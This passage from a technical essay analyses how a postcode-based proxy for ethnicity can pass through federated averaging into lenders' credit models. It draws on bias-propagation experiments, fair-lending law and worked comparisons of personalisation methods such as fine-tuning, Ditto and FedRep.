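Two models may share nearly all their internal features but have heads that use them differently. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) compares two global image models, one trained by clients with similar data and one by clients with very different mixes of image classes. Of 2,048 features extracted jointly from both models, 98.7 per cent were active in both, yet the first model classified 68.3 per cent of images correctly and the second only 43.1 per cent. When the researchers trained a new last layer on the second model's unchanged features, its accuracy rose to 64.7 per cent, so the features still held most of the information and the original head was not using it. Similarly, C's personalised model could keep the district default rate in its body without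 using it in its head, which a swap test would detect but a comparison of the bodies would miss.

### The stand-alone comparison

Suppose the swap test shows that the global model and C's personalised model both use the district default rate. That alone doesn't show inheritance, since C might have learned the same thing from its own loans. C also needs to run the test on its stand-alone model. If moving an applicant from a 3 to a 12 per cent district adds 9 points to the global model's score, C might find any of these:

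| Stand-alone model | Personalised model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| +0 | +6 | C inherited the proxy from the federation |
| +8 | +8 | C's own data would have led to the proxy anyway |
| +0 | +0 | The personalised model does not use the proxy |

The stand-alone model should have the same inputs and structure as the personalised one. C should also train each model several times from different random starts, to see how much the swap effect varies by chance.

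A difference between the two models isn't necessarily a fault. The federation may have supplied a pattern that holds among a client's borrowers but that the client had too few loans to learn on its own. C can check this by testing whether the district default rate improves predictions on loans it held back from training.

*Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* uses stand-alone models for 51 parties, each with 1,000 training records, and a centralised model trained on all their records pooled together. If the centralised model relies on a proxy as heavily as the global model does, that reliance probably comes from the other parties' data. If it relies on the proxy less, something about federated training has increased the global model's reliance.

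### How far explanations differ between federated clients

Few researchers have measured how federated training changes what models base their decisions on. A 2024 review, *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, called for controlled experiments, and *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026) still describes the effect on explanations as little studied. Some of the evidence is hard to interpret. For example, *A Differentially Private Federated Proximal Optimization Framework for Customer Churn Prediction* (2026) reports that billing variables became the strongest predictors in one dataset when training moved from centralised to federated. But the federated version also added noise for privacy, which may have caused the change.

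*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* offers a cleaner measurement. Ten clients trained an image model together, and the researchers found the smallest part of each client's network, which they call a circuit, that could recognise a given class, such as cats. The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either.

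| Overlap between circuits | Similar data | Very different data |
|---|---|---|
| Two clients | about 0.80 | about 0.45 |
| A client and the global model | about 0.85 | about 0.55 |

For comparison, the same client's circuits overlapped by 0.85 to 0.92 from one round to the next. The researchers used one common pool of images to find all the circuits, so the differences come from the models, not the images. A client's model at that stage is the global model after brief local training, much like a fine-tuned personalised model. This suggests that even brief local training can change a model's internal workings considerably when clients' data differ. But different circuits may still respond to the same pattern in an image, so we can't tell from the figures whether the clients' models relied on different inputs.

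Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, measured differences in attributions, including on credit data. They divided each dataset among eight clients, either evenly or so that clients had very different mixes of outcomes, and trained for 15 rounds. For each outcome $c$, client $i$ averages its attributions and converts them into shares that add up to 1, written $E_i^c$. The drift index compares these shares with a reference, $R^c$, across $K$ clients and $C$ outcomes:

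$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{KC}\sum_{i}\sum_{c}\mathrm{JSD}\left(E_i^c \,\|\, R^c\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical shares and at most about 0.69. If the reference split its shares equally between two inputs, a client with an 85 to 15 split would have a drift of about 0.07, and a client with a 65 to 35 split would have a drift of about 0.012.

| Dataset | Similar data | Skewed data | Skewed data with xFedAlign |
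|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0.004 |
| German Credit | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.012 |

The first two columns of results are for clients that explained their models independently. Drift was much higher when their data differed, but this doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in decision logic. Each client averages over its own records, so two clients with the same model could get different shares if their customers differ. The shares also ignore direction, so a model that penalises high-default districts and one that favours them could look identical. And German Credit is small, with 630 training records split among the eight clients.

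The last column shows the effect of xFedAlign, a method that makes clients' explanations more alike. Each client trains a small surrogate model to imitate its main model and sends the surrogate's most important features to the server. The server combines them into a shared explanation, and a penalty pulls each client's surrogate towards it. The penalty does not act on the main models, which make the decisions, so the explanations can converge while the main models stay as different as before. Wasif and colleagues caution that alignment "does not guarantee fairness, calibration, or causal faithfulness".

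The penalty may not account for most of the fall in drift. The independent clients' drift was measured from their own average and xFedAlign's from the shared explanation, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. In a separate test on handwritten digits, removing only the penalty raised drift from 0.084 to 0.093. A lender that uses xFedAlign should run the swap test on the model that scores its applicants, because xFedAlign pushes the surrogate's explanations towards those of the other clients.

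## How a proxy enters the global model and reaches every client

Lender C inherits the district default rate only if training on another lender's data gives the rate a substantial weight and that weight remains after averaging. Area data can easily meet both conditions, because where people live often does predict risk.

### Why a postcode tracks both risk and ethnicity

Neighbours tend to share circumstances that don't appear on a loan application, such as dependence on the same large employer. A district's past default rate captures some of these, so it can improve predictions even when the lender already knows each applicant's payment history. But ethnic mix also varies between districts, so the rate can stand in for ethnicity.

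The most detailed measurements come from British car insurance, not from credit. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues explain how a gap in premiums can arise in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. People from ethnic minorities are more likely to live in urban areas, which tend to have more crime and therefore higher claims. An insurer that prices by area will therefore charge minority customers more on average.

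Estimates of the gap depend heavily on what researchers adjust for. Exploratory research in Citizens Advice's *Discriminatory pricing* put it at about £250 a year. A later version covered 20,495 people who had received debt advice and found a gap of £307 after adjusting for gender, age, income and disability, but not location or claims.

In the FCA comparison mentioned earlier, Barakov and colleagues had data on 6.1 million policies. The data didn't include ethnicity, so they used postcodes to match each policy to a census area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. Their study of a postcode effect therefore used postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity. They then adjusted for expected claims costs, the customer's age, the type of policy and whether the area was urban. In Luton, where 43 per cent of people are from ethnic minorities and the average premium was £627, the adjustment reduced a difference of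 almost £300 to £28.

The small remainder shows that premiums closely follow the insurers' predictions of risk, but those predictions could still be biased. The expected claims costs come from the insurers' own models, which take area characteristics into account. If those models overestimated claims in minority areas, the adjustment would treat the excess as risk. Actual claims also rose with the minority share of the population, which was mostly reassuring. But 53 per cent of the actual figures were missing or zero, so the team couldn't repeat the main analysis with them.

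Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025) describes something close to a swap test. Researchers at the University of Bristol obtained more than 1,000 quotes for a 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback, changing only where she lived. Local crime and collisions affected the price, but drivers in more deprived areas also faced an increase of 15 to 20 per cent that the researchers couldn't directly explain. This is evidence that insurers rely on location, but it doesn't measure the effect on any ethnic group, because deprivation isn't the same as ethnicity.

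In Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*, the insurer Direct Line says that two people of different ethnicities would pay the same price if they had the same postcode and risk profile. Average prices could still differ widely between ethnic groups, because the groups may live in different postcodes.

American evidence on lending is less specific about location. In the National Consumer Law Center press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) cites findings that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, even after accounting for credit score, income and loan size. Postcodes are one of several possible causes of this gap.

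### The law on proxies

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a lender whose neutral-looking rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally, must show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A has a plausible defence for using the district default rate because it predicts default among A's borrowers. C would find the rate harder to defend because it does not predict default among C's borrowers.

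The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, also requires financial firms to monitor whether any group of customers gets different outcomes and to take appropriate action if so. When the FCA asked major motor insurers how they avoided unlawful discrimination, they said they did not collect ethnicity data or use it in pricing. Barakov and colleagues report that the FCA saw no indication of illegal discrimination in the replies. But a firm without ethnicity data will find it hard to check whether another input is acting as a proxy for ethnicity.

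Federal law in the United States has recently moved the other way. From 1977, the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act recognised an "effects test", also called disparate-impact liability, under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects, whatever the lender intended. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the test. Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

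A proxy that reaches a lender through averaging would usually seem to fall outside this prohibition, because nobody designed it to disadvantage anyone. A lender that found the proxy with a swap test and kept it could no longer claim not to know about it, but that knowledge alone wouldn't mean the lender intended the proxy's effect.

The dispute over the rule is about how to read the Act. The CFPB argues that the text bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits without mentioning effects, and that liability for effects may push lenders to consider race. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report, which said courts were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for this Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued over the rule on 29 October 2026, Rouzer reports. The headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces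 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second suit. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

Mortgage lenders can still be liable for discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the CFPB's changes do not affect that Act or state laws. New Jersey adopted its own rule in December 2025. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association has sued to block it. No judge had ruled by early September 2026. According to the suit, the rule would require home lenders to prove that no less discriminatory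 way to reach the same goal existed. C could hardly prove that, because a model without the district default rate would predict its defaults just as well.

The CFPB also has guidance on scoring systems that draw on several lenders, and it seems to apply to federated models. Each lender is responsible for validating the system on its own data when they become available. But validation tests how well the scores predict risk, so C's model could pass because missed payments predict default well, and still give some applicants worse scores because of their district.

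### How averaging spreads a weight

Suppose the three lenders try out federated training on a sample of their records, with 1,000 loans from A and 500 each from B and C. They use logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. They rescale the district default rate so that one unit is a typical difference between districts. These are the weights that each lender's own loans would give the rate:

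| Lender | Loans | Share of the average | Own weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.700 |
| B | 500 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| C | 500 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Global model | 2,000 | 1.00 | | 0.800 |

The global weight of 0.8 is far above what B or C would have learned alone. In logistic regression, a one-unit rise in an input with weight $w$ multiplies the odds of default by $e^w$. If an applicant has a predicted risk of 10 per cent and only her district input is changed, to a district one unit worse, C's own weight would raise her predicted risk to 11 per cent and the global weight would raise it to 20 per cent. A's own weight would raise it to 31 per cent, so joining the federation makes A's model less reliant on the district.

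A's size accounts for only part of the increase at B and C, because the global weight would still be 0.6 if all three lenders counted equally.

Federated averaging combines models after each round of local training, rather than combining finished stand-alone models like this, but it can reach the same global weight. Suppose local training always moves the weight halfway from its current global value to the value that the lender's own loans favour. Starting from zero, the global weight rises to 0.4 after one round, 0.6 after two and 0.7 after three, before settling at 0.8. Even then, C's local training cuts the weight from 0.8 to 0.45 in each round, but A's raises it to 1.1, and averaging brings it back to 0.8. Real training is messier, since the weights on correlated inputs change together and lenders don't all move at the same speed.

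The global model also depends on which clients participate. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that the usual synchronous method of combining updates favours dominant clients and suppresses minority contributions, and asks which clients an aggregation deadline excludes. If C always missed the deadline, the global weight in this example would settle at about 1.03. C could still receive the resulting model, even though it had no chance to lower the weight.

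### The experiment with 51 parties

In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (2023), Chang and Shokri tested whether bias spreads this way. They divided American census data among 51 parties, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico. Every party had the same number of records, so none could dominate the average through size. They trained small neural networks to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance or had a job. They then compared the federated model with the stand-alone models and with the centralised model, which was trained on the pooled records.

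Their main measure of bias was the gap in equalised odds: the largest difference between groups in how often a model gives the favourable prediction to people with the same true outcome. For example, if a model correctly identifies 60 per cent of high-earning men but only 40 per cent of high-earning women, the gap is at least 0.2. These are the average gaps on the parties' own test data:

| Task and groups compared | Stand-alone | Centralised | Federated |
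|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health insurance, sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health insurance, race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |

On the income task, the gap between the sexes rose by 35 per cent when parties moved from stand-alone to federated models. Accuracy rose too, from 73.8 to 78.5 per cent, so a party that checked only accuracy would have seen no reason for concern. Four other ways of combining the parties' models gave almost the same gap. A fifth, Scaffold, reduced it to 0.099 but was less accurate than the stand-alone models.

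Chang and Shokri conclude that the federated algorithm itself adds bias, since the centralised model learned from the same records and had a smaller gap. The income figures for sex support this only modestly. The gap was 0.177 for the centralised model and 0.198 for the federated one, but the centralised gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.030, which is more than the difference between the two models. The evidence is clearer for the difference in how often men and women got the favourable prediction overall, which was 0.203 for the centralised model and 0.217 for the federated one, with much less variation between runs.

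On the health insurance and employment tasks, federation reduced every gap. This may be because the parties had similar mixes of groups in those two datasets but different mixes in the income data. If all the lenders' data produce roughly the same weight, averaging spreads little bias, and each lender still gains from the larger sample.

#### Which parties gained and lost

Most parties ended up with a larger sex gap on the income task than they would have had training alone. Federated training tended to narrow the gap for parties with the largest stand-alone gaps and widen it for those with the smallest. Some of this pattern comes from how the researchers calculate the benefit. They subtract the federated gap from the stand-alone gap, so a party whose stand-alone gap is high by chance will appear to benefit.

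They have better evidence from removing one party's update at a time. Let $\theta_t$ be the global model after round $t$, $\theta_{t,-i}$ the model that averaging would have produced without party $i$, and $\Delta(\theta, D_j)$ the gap on party $j$'s data. The influence of $i$ on $j$ is:

$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t}\left[\Delta(\theta_{t,-i}, D_j) - \Delta(\theta_t, D_j)\right]$$

A negative total means that $i$'s updates widened the gap at $j$. Parties with large stand-alone gaps tended to have a negative influence on the others, and this influence accumulated throughout training. The calculation removes a party from one average at a time, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the party had never joined.

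The researchers also followed the most and least biased parties from round to round. Local training at the least biased party narrowed the gap, and averaging widened it again. The opposite happened at the most biased party. C and A go through the same cycle in the lending example.

#### The weights on sex

Chang and Shokri used integrated gradients to find out what the models had learned. Being male raised the predicted chance of a high income and being female lowered it, while the other inputs had similar attributions for both sexes. The bias therefore came mainly from direct use of sex. During local training, biased parties increased the weights on sex, and averaging passed the increase on to the global model.

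The researchers then rescaled those weights, which made up 104 of the 1,792 parameters in the finished federated model. Multiplying them by 0.1 cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96 and cut accuracy to 67 per cent. Scaling the other weights in the first layer made little difference. This is stronger evidence than the attributions because it shows how the decisions change when the model's reliance on sex changes.

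But for the most biased party, the federated model relied on sex less than the stand-alone model did, though still more than the centralised one. Averaging should reduce reliance in this case, just as it lowers A's weight from 1.4 to 0.8.

Unlike in the lending example, the sensitive attribute in the experiment, sex, was one of the model's inputs. Chang and Shokri could easily find the 104 weights because all of them belonged to that input. A proxy for race might be spread over the district default rate, the nearest branch and several other inputs, so a lender would have no short list of weights to scale down. Chang and Shokri leave proxies such as zip codes to future work.

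Second, every party used the global model unmodified. The researchers suggest personalisation as a possible remedy, since it could stop the global model from completely overwriting each party's own, but they didn't test it. Their results are good evidence that reliance on an input can spread through averaging, but they don't show how much of that reliance remains after a client adapts the model.

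### Later work and attempts to stop the spread

In *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning*, Makhija, Han and colleagues (2024) observed a similar effect among three clients using a census income dataset, where one client's gap in favourable predictions widened after it received the averaged model. When they added a fairness penalty to each client's training, every local model became fair on its own data, but the averaged model remained unfair across the whole federation. A lender therefore can't infer that the global model is fair from the fact that each participant's model passed a local check.

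The proposed method, EquiFL, combines the local penalty with partial sharing. Each client keeps its own last layer and the constants added at each layer, and takes the remaining weights from the server. In a network with several layers, the server would send the weights applied directly to the district default rate. EquiFL could therefore still deliver the proxy to C, and would depend on C's local training to offset it.

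In an appendix, Chang and Shokri tested reweighting the training data, which acts before the averaging. Each party weights its records by the person's group and outcome. When parties did this by sex, the gap between the sexes on the income task fell from 0.198 to 0.045, and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. The gap between racial groups stayed at about 0.52. Reweighting by race reduced that gap to 0.367 but barely changed the gap between the sexes. The parties therefore have to know which group is at risk and record who belongs to it. British motor insurers say they don't record ethnicity.

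A single fairness penalty on the global model can make it less accurate for some clients. *pFedFair* (2025) reports that, as the penalty increased, the global model's predictions moved towards those suited to the federation's largest group, and that it misclassified more people at clients whose populations differed from that group. A lender serving mainly minority borrowers could therefore end up with a worse model.

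The server can also give biased clients less influence. A client might even introduce bias on purpose: Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, found that a single malicious client could increase bias by up to 90 per cent while the global model stayed accurate. *Fairis* (2026) sets each client's share of the average according to a fairness score:

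$$\omega_k \propto \eta - \mathcal{F}_k$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_k$ is client *k*'s bias and $\eta$ is a constant large enough to keep every share positive. Suppose A reports a bias of 0.5, B and C each report 0.1, and $\eta$ is 1. A's share falls from 50 to about 22 per cent, and the global weight on the district default rate falls from 0.8 to 0.46. Much of that reduction comes from ignoring the lenders' sizes, since equal shares alone would have lowered the weight to 0.6.

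*Fairis* guarantees that a more biased client loses influence, provided clients report their scores honestly. It doesn't guarantee fairer decisions, which also depend on whether the honest clients' data carry enough information about fairness. The score also doesn't identify a proxy. If A's bias came from some other input, the server would still reduce A's influence over every weight, including the useful ones. And A would receive a model that gives the district default rate a weight of 0.46, although the records of A's own borrowers support 1.4.

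## What each personalisation method keeps from the global model

In the lending example, averaging leaves lender C with a global model that gives the district default rate a weight of 0.8, although a model trained only on C's loans would give it 0.1. The personalisation methods below are roughly ordered, starting with those that let C adapt the whole global model and ending with those in which lenders exchange only predictions.

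How much of the proxy remains depends on C's borrowers as well as on the method. Write $g$ for the global weight (0.8), $v$ for the weight that C's own loans favour (0.1) and $w$ for the weight in C's personalised model. Near its lowest point, C's prediction error is roughly a parabola:

$$L_C(w) \approx L_C(v) + \frac{h}{2}(w-v)^2$$

The curvature $h$ measures how fast the error grows as $w$ moves away from $v$. In a linear model that minimises half the squared error, $h$ is the variance of the district default rate among C's borrowers. In logistic regression, $h$ also depends on how uncertain the predictions are, and the parabola is only an approximation. If C lends in many districts and their rates are typically two units from the average, $h$ is 4. If 19 in 20 of its borrowers live in one district and the rest in a district with a rate one unit higher, $h$ is about 0.05.

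### Fine-tuning and meta-learned starting points

The simplest method is to fine-tune the finished global model on C's loans. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, describe this as widely adopted, partly because the federation doesn't have to change how it trains the global model. Each training step moves the weight by the slope of the error, $h(w-v)$, times a step size $s$:

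$$w_{t+1} = w_t - s\,h\,(w_t - v)$$

The gap between $w$ and $v$ therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-sh$ at every step. After $t$ steps from the global weight:

$$w_t = v + (1-sh)^t\,(g-v)$$

With 20 steps of size 0.1, the weight falls to 0.10 if C lends in many districts, but only to 0.73 if nearly all its borrowers live in one. In the second case, C would need about 138 steps to halve the gap. If all its borrowers lived in one district, $h$ would be zero and the weight would not change. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) similarly proves that, in two-layer linear networks, fine-tuning changes the internal features only along directions that occur in the training data.

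Training for longer would eventually remove the proxy from a model with two inputs and hundreds of loans. It may not do so in a model with more weights than the client has records, because many settings of the weights then fit those records perfectly. Cheng, Chadha and Duchi (2021), in *Federated Asymptotics*, show that a linear model of this kind, fine-tuned until it stops changing, ends up at the setting closest to the global model:

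$$\hat\theta_k = \arg\min_\theta \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{global}}\rVert \quad \text{such that } \theta \text{ fits all of client } k\text{'s records}$$

They also calculate how much the client inherits from the global model. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, fine-tuning a model with $d$ weights on a client's $n_k$ records leaves a share $1 - n_k/d$ of the squared difference between the shared weights and the client's true weights. For a client with 500 records, that share would be half with 1,000 weights and 95 per cent with 10,000.

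A federation can also choose the starting point with fine-tuning in mind, an approach known as meta-learning. In one version, Per-FedAvg, each client takes a single step of size $\alpha$ from the shared model:

$$\theta_k(w) = w - \alpha \nabla f_k(w)$$

Here $f_k$ is client *k*'s error. The server looks for the $w$ that gives the lowest average error *after* that step. In the one-weight example, this need not produce a more neutral starting point. If $h$ is the same at every lender, all the gaps shrink by the same factor, so the best starting weight is the same average as before. C again starts from 0.8 if the server weights lenders by size. Cheng and colleagues find that in their linear setting, simple fine-tuning has the same error in the limit as meta-learning.

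### A penalty for leaving the global model

C can instead train a model of its own while paying a penalty for moving away from the global one. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, have each client minimise

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{p}{2}\lVert v_k - w^*\rVert^2$$

where $F_k$ is the error on the client's data, $v_k$ its personalised model and $w^*$ the global model. In each round the client trains its copy of the global model as usual and sends back the changes. It also trains the personalised model, which never leaves the client, by repeating the step

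$$v_k \leftarrow v_k - s\left(\nabla F_k(v_k) + p\,(v_k - w^t)\right)$$

With $p$ at zero the result is a stand-alone model, and as $p$ grows it approaches the global model. For a single weight, the best value is where the two pulls balance, $h(w-v) + p(w-g) = 0$, which gives

$$w = \frac{hv + pg}{h+p}$$

This is a weighted average in which C's data count for $h$ and the global model for $p$. With $p$ at 1, C's weight on the district default rate is 0.24 if it lends in many districts and 0.77 if nearly all its borrowers live in one. Once the weight has settled, training for longer doesn't change it, unlike in fine-tuning.

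Whether 1 is a sensible penalty is another matter. Li and colleagues derive the most accurate value for a class of linear problems:

$$p^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the outcomes, $n$ the number of local records and $\tau^2$ the variance of the true weights across clients. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, C has 500 loans and $\tau^2$ is 0.4 (roughly the variance of the three lenders' weights), then $p^*$ is 0.005. With that penalty, C's weight would drop to about 0.16 even with its borrowers concentrated in one district. A penalty therefore preserves the proxy only when $p$ is large compared with the information in C's loans.

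In practice clients don't know $\tau^2$. In Li and colleagues' experiments, they chose the penalty from a few values, such as 0.1, 1 and 2, by testing on held-back data. This works for overall accuracy, but C's held-back loans would contain little information about the district weight, so the choice would depend mostly on other inputs. If a strong penalty helps with those, it also keeps the district weight close to the global value. The formula for $p^*$ doesn't solve this, because it assumes that every client's data are equally informative about every weight.

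pFedMe, from Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, uses the same penalty but also changes how the server learns the shared model. In Ditto the personalised models have no effect on the global one. In pFedMe each client pulls the shared model towards its personalised model. With a single weight, the strength of that pull works out as $hp/(h+p)$, which can never exceed $p$. If A had a curvature of 4 and C one of 0.05, A's data would count 80 times as much as C's in ordinary training on the average error (leaving aside size), but only about 17 times as much in pFedMe with $p$ at 1. This limits how far one lender with very informative data can set the proxy for everyone, though C's influence would still be small.

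The shape of the penalty matters as well. *Personalized Federated Learning for Tensor Regression* (2026) first estimates a shared model and then has each client estimate a sparse deviation from it, using a penalty on the absolute size of each change. With one weight, C would minimise

$$\frac{h}{2}(w-v)^2 + p\,|w-g|$$

If $h\,|g-v|$ is no larger than $p$, C does best to leave the weight unchanged. With $p$ at 1, C would keep the full 0.8 if its borrowers were in one district, but would move to 0.35 if they were in many. Such a model is easy to audit because C can list the weights it changed, but the others are exact copies of the shared weights. The paper's error bound for the client's deviation includes a term for the error in the shared estimate, so that error carries through to the personalised model.

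### Mixing a local and a global model

In model interpolation, C trains a stand-alone model, $h_l$, and combines its output with that of the global model, $h_c$. Mansour and colleagues write the mixture as

$$\lambda\, h_l + (1-\lambda)\, h_c$$

With $\lambda$ at one half and linear scores, C's weight on the district default rate is 0.45. The curvature doesn't appear in this calculation, so C keeps half the gap even if it lends in many districts and has ample evidence against the proxy. These are the results for the methods so far:

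| Method | Many districts ($h=4$) | Nearly all in one district ($h=0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, unchanged | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning, 20 steps of size 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Penalty, $p=1$ | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Equal mix | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Stand-alone model, fully trained | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Mixing keeps more of the proxy than fine-tuning or the penalty when C has good local evidence, and less when C has little, so no method is best at dropping the proxy for both kinds of borrower.

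C would normally choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on its own loans, picking a larger $\lambda$ if the local model did better overall. It could also train the two parts together, in which case the local part could learn a weight of −0.6, giving the mixture a weight of $0.5 \times (-0.6) + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.1$. Mansour and colleagues point out that training the two models separately before mixing them isn't always optimal.

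In Liu and colleagues' version of joint training, each client adds the scores that a private "supervisor" network and a shared network give the input. The supervisor trains first in each round, so it can correct the shared network's score. Its structure can differ between clients. In the linear example, the supervisor would need to learn a weight of −0.7 to cancel most of the shared 0.8, and with borrowers concentrated in one district, it would learn this as slowly as fine-tuning does.

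In one personalisation method, the server keeps a separate version of the shared network for each client and gives more influence to clients with similar data. It judges similarity by the proportions of each outcome. Two lenders with a 5 per cent default rate would count as identical, so one could learn mostly from the other even if district predicted default at only one of them.

Mansour and colleagues also propose mixing data instead of models, so that C would train on its own loans together with a sample from the whole federation. The sampled records would add evidence about districts, and because C's borrowers are all in one place, those records would largely determine the district weight. Lenders that can't share records would struggle to use this method, and Mansour and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem.

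### Why C's own test data hardly show the proxy

An inherited proxy is most likely to persist when local data contain little information about it, which also makes it hard to detect with local tests. Suppose C uses the penalty and ends up with a weight of 0.77. The extra error, compared with the ideal weight of 0.1, is $\frac{h}{2}(0.77-0.1)^2$, or about 0.011 on C's own concentrated borrowers. If C started lending in many districts and 0.1 was still the ideal weight, the extra error would be about 0.89, or 80 times as large.

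The difference could be considerable for an individual. If the earlier applicant, with a predicted risk of 10 per cent, differed only in living in a district one unit worse, a weight of 0.77 would raise her predicted risk to 19 per cent, while C's own weight would raise it to 11 per cent. C may already have a few such borrowers, but if they are only one in 20, their scores will have little effect on C's average accuracy.

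Chen and colleagues found that local accuracy can hide large differences in neural networks too. On a collection of digit images from different sources, fine-tuning the whole network and training the last layer first both gave about 91 per cent accuracy on clients' own data. On other clients' data, the first method gave 68 per cent and the second 83 per cent. A client therefore can't infer from its own test data how a personalised model will treat people from elsewhere. The drop in accuracy here came from local training damaging useful shared features, and it doesn't show that either network used an inherited proxy.

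Inheriting the global weight is reasonable here, because a client with little evidence about a weight still needs a value for it, and other lenders' experience may be a better guess than zero. If C expands into districts like A's, the global weight could prove right. But C would be applying it to new applicants without having been able to check it on its existing ones.

#### Correlated inputs and deep networks

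The one-weight formulas assume that the district default rate varies independently of the other inputs. Suppose the lenders also record the default rate around the applicant's nearest branch, and the two rates are equal for all of C's borrowers. C's loans can determine only the sum of the two weights. If the global model has weights of 0.8 on the district rate and 0 on the branch rate, and the total that best fits C's loans is 0.1, fine-tuning lowers both weights equally, to 0.45 and −0.35.

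C's local predictions would now be right, but the model would still have more than half its original weight on the district, with the branch input cancelling it. If an applicant's district and branch area had different rates, the proxy would affect the score again. A swap test that changed both inputs together would measure a combined weight of 0.1 and miss this, so C should also change each input separately.

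Deep networks depart further from the formulas because different inputs share internal weights. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) describes a small network trained on four classes and then fine-tuned on two. The internal features of the two absent classes also moved, each following the nearest class still in the data. A proxy's influence could likewise grow or shrink in a network even though C's loans contained no direct evidence about it.

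The direction of such changes is hard to predict. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning degraded features from earlier training, whereas a method with two very different learning rates caused almost no degradation. Preserving inherited features is usually the aim, but it would also preserve those that carry a proxy. The linear results therefore suggest why a proxy might survive, but experiments on fine-tuned networks are needed to determine how often it does.

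### A shared body with a private head

Some methods stop sharing part of the network altogether. Clients train one body together, and each keeps its own head. Three well-known methods differ mainly in when they train the head:

- **FedPer:** each client trains the body and head together but sends only the body to the server, as *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) explains.
- **FedRep:** each client first trains its head on the current body, then trains the body with that head fixed, and sends only the body.
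- **FedBABU:** all clients use the same random head, which they leave unchanged while they train the body. Each client fine-tunes the head afterwards.

Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, who developed FedRep, write its objective as

$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ \min_{h_k} f_k(h_k \circ \phi)$$

where $\phi$ is the body, $h_k$ is client *k*'s head (not the curvature) and $n$ is the number of clients. The body produces only a small number of features, so a client has few weights to learn locally.

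If the body passes on a proxy as a separate feature, a private head can drop it by giving that feature a weight near zero. The head can't do this if the body has already combined the proxy with something useful. Suppose the body produces only one feature, missed payments plus 0.8 times the district default rate, with both inputs on the same scale. The best weights for C are 1 for missed payments and 0.1 for the district rate, but its head can only multiply the feature by a single number. If the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best multiplier is 0.66, which gives weights of 0.66 and 0.53. C can reduce its reliance on the district rate only by also relying less on missed payments.

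Conversely, the body may leave out something C needs. If job tenure predicted default only among C's borrowers, a body with room for few features might discard it, and no head could recover it, however many loans C had. A private head therefore lets C choose only among the features that were useful to the federation, not among all the original inputs.

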